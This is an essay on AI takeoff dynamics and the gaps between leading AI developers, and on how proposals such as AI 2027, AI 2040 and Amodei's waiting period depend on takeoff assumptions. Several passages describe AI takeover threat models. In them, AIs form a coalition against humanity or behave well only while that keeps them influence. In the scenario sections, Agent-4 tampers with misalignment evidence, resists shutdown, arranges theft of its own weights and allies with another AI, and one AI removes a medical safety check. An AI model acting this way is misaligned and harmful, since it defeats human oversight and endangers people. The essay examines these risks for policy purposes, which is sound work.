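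Companies' takeoffs may also start closer together than chance would suggest. If two companies were waiting for the same new chips, they could begin within days of each other, and even a takeoff lasting only a few weeks might not put one far ahead of the other.

Theft could also keep a lead from giving one actor control. Hendrycks and Khoja think well-resourced states could steal information from most AI companies. A state that copied a model just before it began to improve itself could start its own takeoff almost immediately, if it had enough chips. If the developer published the model, everyone with enough chips could do the same. The number of leading powers would then depend largely on how many actors had a lot of computing power.

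Even if several powers share control, people might not be among them. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects that twenty superintelligent AIs with different goals would cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. The AIs might be able to examine one another's code to check that each would keep its promises, which people could not do reliably.

The AIs might not need people's support either. Suppose three AIs each control 30% of the world's economic and military power, people control the other 10%, and any coalition with more than half can impose its terms. Two AIs have 60%, while one AI and people have 40%. Adding people never turns a losing coalition into a winning one, so their 10% gives them no bargaining power. If people and the three AIs each controlled 25%, a coalition would need three of the four to win, and people's support would be as valuable as an AI's.

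In a comment on his review, Kokotajlo describes a similar outcome in which powerful AIs form a coalition to overthrow human control, much as a political movement might launch a revolution. This could happen after a gradual takeoff too, and no single AI would need a decisive advantage over the others.

If the three AIs took everything people owned, two of them might later do the same to the third. Each might therefore prefer a rule that protected everybody's property, just as the members of Bostrom's group of 100 have a reason to keep the existing rules. But this protection would fail if the AIs could make binding promises to protect only one another's property. Such promises could also turn the AIs into a singleton.

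## How far apart leading AI developers are

Two companies are more likely to go through a takeoff together if they are close when it starts, and the leading American ones currently look very close. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, breaking the record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On November 17, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2.

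### What five points mean

The index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI. No single benchmark stays useful for long, because early models fail nearly every task and later ones pass nearly every task. Epoch AI therefore uses a statistical method from educational testing, which gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty:

*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))*

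Here *s* measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores, so it can compare two models even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Fable 5.2's five-point lead over the previous record equaled about four months of progress when it came out. OpenAI had a model at about the same level roughly a week later.

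Release dates alone can produce a gap of nearly this size. Suppose two equally good companies each release a model every six months, three months apart. Whichever released last is ahead by three months of progress, or 3.5 points, until the other releases its next model. Scores from a single day would show a clear leader, even though the lead changes every three months.

The ranking also depends on which index is used. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra matches Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index but trails it by three points on a similar index from Artificial Analysis. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) notes that on the Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task and wrote almost four times as much text as the median competitor. A company can gain part of a lead by letting its model think for longer.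 In a race to automate research, cost matters as well as the score, because it limits how many copies of the model a company can afford to run.

The index scores also don't show how close a model is to replacing a researcher. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Two models with the same index score can both be well short of the ability that would start a takeoff, or one can be much closer to it than the other.

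OpenAI and Anthropic have also published a simpler measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before its developers train it for particular jobs. People often convert it to perplexity, *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two companies with the same loss could therefore have models of very different ability. Losses are also comparable only if the companies measure them on the same text.

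### Chinese and open-weight models

The best models with downloadable weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are Chinese, and they are months behind the best American models. One way to measure this lag is to find how much earlier a leading model reached the follower's score. Using this method in January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Seven months is about eight points at the usual rate. The estimate is similar to the six months Gan assumed for a follower, but it may be too low if followers train their models specifically for well-known tests.

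An advance spreads very quickly when the developer publishes the model's weights. Anyone with enough chips can then run the model, examine it and train it further, though the weights do not reveal the data or methods used to produce it. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so their American rivals can study them closely. The leading American companies mostly sell access to their models and keep the weights private.

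Followers can also train their models on the answers of rival models, even if they can only pay for access to those models. Developers try to detect and block this, but they cannot easily tell a rival's questions from a customer's. Falling prices also help followers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. This makes older abilities widely available, but not the newest ones.

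American rules on chips could widen the gap between American and Chinese developers. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad instead of importing them. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to unnamed sources cited by *The Business Times*, the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. That would increase its average lag even if each new model were as good as before, because a company's best model is three months old on average if it releases every six months, and six months old if it releases every twelve.

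Some chips still reach China despite the rules, however. Stewart describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips there through Malaysia. Stewart also describes research finding that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply. Chip controls therefore seem more likely to put Chinese companies further behind than to stop them from following.

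### One theorem, two companies

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an important conjecture in computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for *n* variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Trying every combination can take 2^*n* steps. Researchers had found faster methods, but the number of steps still grew like 2^(*cn*) for some constant *c* above zero, and the hypothesis was that this held for every possible method. The new algorithms disprove it because their exponent grows more slowly than *n*.

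OpenAI released its result on October 26. Anthropic posted its own and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16, with no human input. By that account, Anthropic's model did not get the idea from OpenAI's announcement.

The timing suggests that the two companies' best models reached the necessary ability at about the same time. If each company had been equally likely to find the algorithm on any day in a two-year period, independently of the other, the chance of both finding it within a month of each other would be only about 8%. But this is weak evidence, because people notice coincidences more than results that only one company found, and both companies could draw on the same published research. OpenAI may also have found its proof well before releasing it.

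The case also shows how short-lived a lead in a single idea can be. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes how researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Secrecy would not have protected either company's lead for long, since the other found the result anyway. This resembles Yudkowsky's global scenario, in which somebody else can always solve nearly as much of a problem as the leader. But companies want credit for a famous theorem, whereas they have good reason to hide a better way of training models. Outsiders might never hear about such a method, whether one company found it or two found it independently.

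### Gains inside one company

The main evidence for a local gain comes from unreleased models. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, notes that Kaplan's article mentions an internal Anthropic model that scored 186.3 on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Anthropic's public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, about seven points lower. That gap is larger than the one between Fable 5.2 and the previous public record. If a point on AECI is worth about the same as a point on the Epoch index, a seven-point gain takes about six months at the old rate of progress and three months at twice that rate. Anthropic's rivals also have unreleased models, so outsiders cannot tell which company is ahead.

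Outside testers can also have trouble measuring models that are already on sale. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but that only approved organisations can use Mythos, which lacks some of Fable's safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the earlier Fable 5's safeguards sent about 8% of the tasks in one index to a weaker model, so the published score partly measured that weaker model.

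A stronger private model matters most for takeoff if it helps to build the next one. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, but research does not necessarily speed up in proportion. If a researcher spends half their time coding and half on work that AI cannot help with, making coding instant only doubles their output. According to a comment on Thomas Kwa's post, which models how much faster Anthropic's researchers work, easier coding lets a product team test more ideas, but the team finds good ones about as often as before.

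METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the overall effect in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR compared how fast AECI scores had risen since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

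That result depends on the method used to analyse the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR settled on a speed-up of about two but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

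The guess about AI's share is hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests it believes it has useful knowledge that its rivals lack.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast (Eli Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Treating 80% as AI's share of the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives about this number, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

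A 1.7-fold speed-up in progress requires a much larger one in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out for a doubling of progress:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power. If each used to supply half of it and only software has sped up, software must now improve three times as fast for the total to double.
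2. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and the computing power for experiments has not changed, tripling the pace takes 3², or nine, times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much in total.

The first step uses round numbers as an example. Cotra allows for a two- to threefold improvement in software, which would take four to nine times as much labour before the third step. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, which fits her estimate surprisingly well. But staff are probably poor judges of this. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because people rarely give well-calibrated answers to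 such questions.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to forecast when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Extending recent progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027, and extending the staff's reports gives mid-2028. They also filtered the many possible histories simulated by their existing model, keeping only those with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The median date in those histories is February 2027. The methods rely on some of the same evidence from Anthropic, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

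None of this shows that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals. If Anthropic had been level with OpenAI in October 2025 and had since improved at 1.9 times the usual 14 points a year while OpenAI kept to the usual rate, Anthropic would have been about 13 points ahead a year later. But the two companies' best public models are roughly level. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI has sped up too, which fits Stewart's report that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is soaring. Anthropic may instead have started behind, or it may be keeping more of its progress private. So far, the evidence for a feedback loop inside a company is considerably stronger than the evidence that only one company has it.

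### Economic growth so far

Faster AI research has not yet led to anything like the economic growth in Christiano's test, which requires world output to double in four years before it first doubles in one. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate. At that rate, output would take more than 16 years to double. Output per hour of work, which should rise if AI makes workers more productive, was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

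Part of the growth comes from building AI rather than using it. A new data centre adds to output during construction, whether or not the AI later proves useful. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), estimates that this construction has raised US output by about 0.3% so far. The effect is small for such a large boom because most of the money goes to imports. Furman considers the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

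Christiano would expect ordinary growth at this stage if AI cannot yet do enough of the world's work to speed up the economy. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at around 5% until a superintelligent AI suddenly took over. Their predictions differ only on what happens next, so even a year of growth at 4% hardly favours either of them. Several years of growth at 10%, then 20%, would strongly favour Christiano.

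There may not be enough time for growth to pass Christiano's test. Suppose world output first doubles within a single year in 2029. To pass the test, it would also have to double over the four years from 2025 to 2028. If it grew by 3.5% a year in 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 37% a year in 2027 and 2028. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, which would leave little time for such growth to come first. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano went on a podcast in November 2026 to warn about how fast AI is advancing.

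### Small gaps before a takeoff

Gaps this small may hardly matter at today's pace, but they could matter a great deal if capability began to double every month. More of the progress would also come from AI itself. If AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, about 41% of its current pace depends on AI, and with a tenfold speed-up, 90% would. Companies have stayed close while most of their progress came from human researchers, who read the same papers and sometimes change employers, and from chips that several companies could buy. We have little evidence about how close they would stay if most progress came from private models.

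A company that fell slightly behind might catch up, for example by using a rival's models for its own research. That would work only while the rival sold access to models good enough to help. Theft could close a much larger gap. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trains an AI that can replace its researchers, China will probably be able to steal its training method and perhaps its weights.

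Outsiders might not notice a gap opening if the leader reserved its best model for its own research and kept selling older ones that matched its rivals' products. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of a company's AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its computing power. If every leading company did this, outsiders could at least see whether one had automated much more of its research than the others.

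## How AI strategy proposals depend on takeoff assumptions

Some proposals for preventing harm from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) make sense only if takeoff is short or one project wins, while others would be useful in almost any takeoff.

### One misaligned AI or many

If one AI ends up in control, its goals determine what happens to everyone else. If those goals are bad, nobody can stop it or try again with a better design. But only one project has to get its AI right, and a careful developer with a secure lead could take its time.

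If many AIs of similar ability remain, one developer's mistake need not be irreversible. Other AIs could help catch an AI that broke the law, courts could punish its owner, and the AI might gain more by trading than by fighting. But competition would push developers to release AIs they did not understand, and nobody could make every developer stop.

Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes how a disaster might happen without a single winner. One danger is that people train AIs to improve whatever is easy to measure. For example, an AI might reduce reported crimes without making anyone safer. As such systems take over more decisions, people gradually lose the ability to understand or correct the direction of society. The other danger is that some AIs learn to seek influence and behave well only while that helps them keep it. Once they run much of the economy, a war or a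 cyberattack might cause some of them to fail or stop cooperating. This would put pressure on the rest, and the failures could spread until people could not regain control.

Whether several AIs are safer than one depends on how closely their failures are linked. Suppose every AI has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If a single AI is in control, the chance of disaster is 10%. With five AIs, it could be much higher or much lower:

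| | Failures are independent | All five share any flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One misaligned AI is enough for a disaster | 41% | 10% |
| A disaster takes at least three misaligned AIs | 0.9% | 10% |

If attack is easier than defence, one misaligned AI may be enough to cause a disaster, and having five AIs instead of one makes a disaster about four times as likely. If the aligned AIs can contain one or two misaligned ones, the risk falls below 1%. But having five AIs makes no difference if they all share the same flaw, which is a serious possibility because the leading developers use similar methods and can train their models on one another's answers.

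### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone, whoever built it. They want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful graphics chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Leading developers were training models on tens of thousands of chips when the book came out.

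Collier's *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine *Asterisk*, argues that the book's case needs a fast takeoff, meaning rapid, sharp progress from below human level to above it at most or all intellectual tasks. Collier quotes the book's claim that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." The book argues that people can hardly ever solve a difficult technical problem without learning from their mistakes. Collier answers that this assumes today's AIs are too different from superintelligence to teach us anything about it. If progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, she expects us to get more than one attempt. She complains that the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction and never defends it, although it plays a major role in the AI takeover story in chapters seven to nine.

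In response to an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky said he does not believe his arguments depend on a fast takeoff. He seems to be at least partly right. Even if AI improves gradually, an AI may eventually be able to defeat everyone if it tries. Until then, developers can test only weaker AIs, which have less to gain from rebelling. An AI that waits until it is confident it can hide everything, as in Yudkowsky's 2021 example, would also be dangerous after a slow takeoff.

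But this argument does not show that experience with weaker AIs is useless. Developers can learn more from the last harmless system the more closely it resembles the first dangerous one. A gradual takeoff would therefore not remove the danger, but it would make near-certainty that everyone will die harder to justify. Collier's objection is stronger against that near-certainty than against the basic worry.

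The word "anyone" in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also allows for many projects. Collier thinks the book's proposals nevertheless assume a single superintelligent AI that no other system could monitor or counter. If rival AIs could restrain one another, the case for a complete ban would be much weaker. Yudkowsky expects rival AIs to cooperate against people instead, so he would want the ban even if there were twenty superintelligent AIs.

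The limit of eight chips makes most sense if methods spread widely and improve quickly. Suppose training a dangerous AI takes 20,000 chips today, and better methods cut that number to a third every year. After seven years, about nine chips would be enough. If AI made research ten times as fast, the same drop would take about eight months. In a slow takeoff, governments could start with a much higher limit and lower it as methods improved, so the case for such a strict limit now would be weaker. They would still have good reason to monitor large data centres, because even a slow takeoff could end with a dangerous AI.

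### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates AI research. The scenario has two endings, one with a decision to slow down and the other with a decision to race. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario "not a recommendation or exhortation", but they prefer the decision to slow down.

*AI 2027* describes a short takeoff. In its race ending, OpenBrain has an AI that can replace the best programmers in March 2027 and one that greatly surpasses people at every intellectual task in December. *AI 2027* says that progress in 2027 might plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, suggests treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that progress would probably be slower. Collier cites *AI 2027* as an example of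 a more gradual view, in which several competing AIs improve over years, but that describes the scenario poorly, because one company goes from automated programming to superintelligence in nine months.

AI 2027 assumes from the start that OpenBrain leads, with its competitors "3–9 months behind." OpenBrain's AIs then make its research on algorithms 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, 3 times as fast in January 2027, 10 times in June 2027 and 50 times in September 2027. Computing power still grows at its usual rate, so the tenfold speed-up makes overall progress about five times as fast. At September's pace, OpenBrain does more research on algorithms in two months than people alone would do in eight years.

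Spillover shortens this lead but doesn't eliminate it. China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, and its spies learn about later ones. But in August the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is still progressing only half as fast as OpenBrain, mainly because it has fewer chips. China has 10% of the world's computing power for AI, while OpenBrain alone has 20%.

A lead gives a developer time for safety work only if its leaders are willing to give up some of that lead. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence in the autumn that their latest AI, Agent-4, is misaligned. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it, after opponents of stopping argue that DeepCent is only two months behind. By November, DeepCent is three months behind, and China offers major concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the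 president, "Why stop when we are winning?", now using the wider lead as a reason to continue.

A later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), shows what might happen if OpenBrain's lead were smaller, with two American rivals only a month behind. Competition makes the companies release their AIs early, and one AI causes four deaths in hospitals after removing a safety check from medical software. But having rivals also lets the government use OpenBrain's Agent-4 and a competitor's AI, Elara-3, to test each other for misalignment. Although Agent-4 tampers with the evidence, the government orders OpenBrain to shut it down and continues with Elara-3.

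Having rivals also helps Agent-4 survive. It secretly lets China steal a copy, then allies with DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned. Later it publishes its weights and offers to help governments that fear American domination. Meanwhile, the two smaller American companies merge, and the government sells the merged company most of OpenBrain's computing power. The race between three American companies therefore ends with one dominant project.

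This story cannot isolate the effect of a smaller lead, because it also assumes that Agent-4 would resist being shut down, that alignment is slightly easier and that the government is somewhat more competent. Still, the mechanisms are plausible. With rivals a month behind, OpenBrain could not slow the whole field by itself, so the case for one company voluntarily slowing down would be weaker. A country could more easily shut down an AI it distrusted if it had another. Protecting weights from theft would remain at least as important, because a stolen copy abroad might find an ally.

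*AI 2027* also depends on software improving quickly without a matching increase in chips. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains that takeoff could take decades if a shortage of computing power held back research and if factories and regulation limited the use of AI. The committee would then have years to investigate Agent-4, and an emergency slowdown would be less urgent. Better tests for misalignment would still be valuable, and researchers would have more time to develop them.

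### *AI 2040*

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends a strategy it calls Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, who led the project, as wanting the development to take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year". The plan therefore assumes that takeoff would be short if nobody intervened.

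Under Plan A, whether gains stay local is partly a choice. The plan calls for "multiple companies across multiple countries" to advance slowly together, mainly by requiring them to share their research. *Total research transparency would be nice* quotes the key commitment: "We'll agree to let each other see all the AI research." Data centres that serve customers could keep their work private, but a company that had to show its research to its rivals could not easily build up a large stock of secret ideas.

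This would address more than misalignment. On a podcast published by Lawfare, Kokotajlo ranked the problems he and his colleagues want to solve, with loss of control over AI first and concentration of power second, followed by a third world war, unemployment and terrorism. He called fully automated AI research "a power grab" even if the AI obeyed its owners perfectly, because a chief executive with an army of obedient superintelligences might be able to control the US government.

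Without safeguards, sharing research could make a collapse of the agreement more dangerous. Every participant would know the best methods, so the race could restart with several projects very close together. More computing power would also let them move faster, as in Gan's simulations of a pause. Under Plan A, the participants would therefore destroy the computing power they had added since the deal, in some cases with switches that their rivals controlled.

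*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter approach, which is to halt the development of superintelligence until developers can build it safely, potentially for decades. One disadvantage is that a hidden project might matter more if everyone else had stopped. If the world had dismantled most of its AI chips, someone with a secret stock of 100,000 might take the lead. Under Plan A, the same project would have to compete with legal projects that had far more chips and were still improving. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends partly on how reliably inspectors could find hidden chips.

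If automated research sped up progress only slightly, so that superintelligence would not arrive until 2040 even without strict limits on automation, those limits would add little. Governments would then have less reason to make such a demanding agreement. The plan's research sharing would still be useful in this slower takeoff because it could prevent one company from gradually gaining control.

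The plan's preference for several companies is more vulnerable to politics. One reader of the announcement argued that if a government took superintelligence seriously, it would not leave it in private hands. If the United States and China each took over their AI companies, there could still be two comparable powers, but each country would have only one project. An agreement between them might prevent a global singleton but not stop a small group from gaining control of either country.

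### Amodei's waiting period

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he regretted having so little happen in *AI 2040* before the agreement with China. He now thinks serious regulation at home would make an agreement more likely. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes regulation of this kind. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could make the wait substantially longer. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait first, which Amodei said could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

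The proposal assumes that AI's help with research could make progress accelerate dangerously. Amodei calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Suppose each new model takes the same amount of research to develop but doubles the speed of later research, and the company needs six months to develop its second model. The table shows when later models would be ready if the company had to wait two months before using each one for research.

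| | Third model | Fourth model | Fifth model | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | Month 9 | Month 10.5 | Month 11.3 | Month 11.6 |
| Two-month wait | Month 10 | Month 12.5 | Month 14 | Month 15 |

The delay grows from one month to almost three and a half months. But if each model made research only 10% faster, the wait would delay the third model by less than a week. A waiting period therefore has the largest effect in the fast takeoffs Amodei worries about, and it causes little delay if the feedback is weak.

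In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Even in a fast takeoff, a waiting period may bring a much shorter delay than he hopes. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During the wait, the company would continue its research with its previous model, which would be only slightly worse.

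Eli Lifland (2026) gives similar figures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. His figures and the earlier ones both come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

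The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher about Anthropic's experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might take AI to a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would delay this by only 84 days, even if all other research stopped during each one. However, Amodei calls the 14 days a small first step, and the waiting period is one of five principles he wants in legislation.

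Amodei writes of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI" rather than a single winner, and part of his strategy depends on ideas spreading between them. Anthropic can publish safety methods for other companies to adopt, and carefully built AI can help defend people against badly built AI. If one project could leave everyone else behind within weeks, these benefits would matter much less, because almost everything would depend on that project's own precautions. A compulsory waiting period and outside inspectors would still help if they covered that project.

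The proposal also depends on how far the United States is ahead of China. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's view as that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is far too short for this. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement with China. If that failed, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

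If the United States had a six-month lead, a four-month waiting period would cut it to two months. Anthropic argues in a policy essay that tighter chip controls and action against companies that train on American models' answers might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. But that is about as much time as Amodei asked for in September, so using all of it would let China catch up unless China slowed down too. China might well slow down somewhat, since it would have less to copy.

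Theft could make the waiting period counterproductive if it applied only in the United States. If China stole each American model as soon as it was ready, Chinese researchers could use it during the 60 days in which its developer could not, which would help China catch up. Better security would reduce this problem. An agreement that imposed the same wait on both countries would remove much of the advantage of stealing the model, provided that each could verify the other's compliance.
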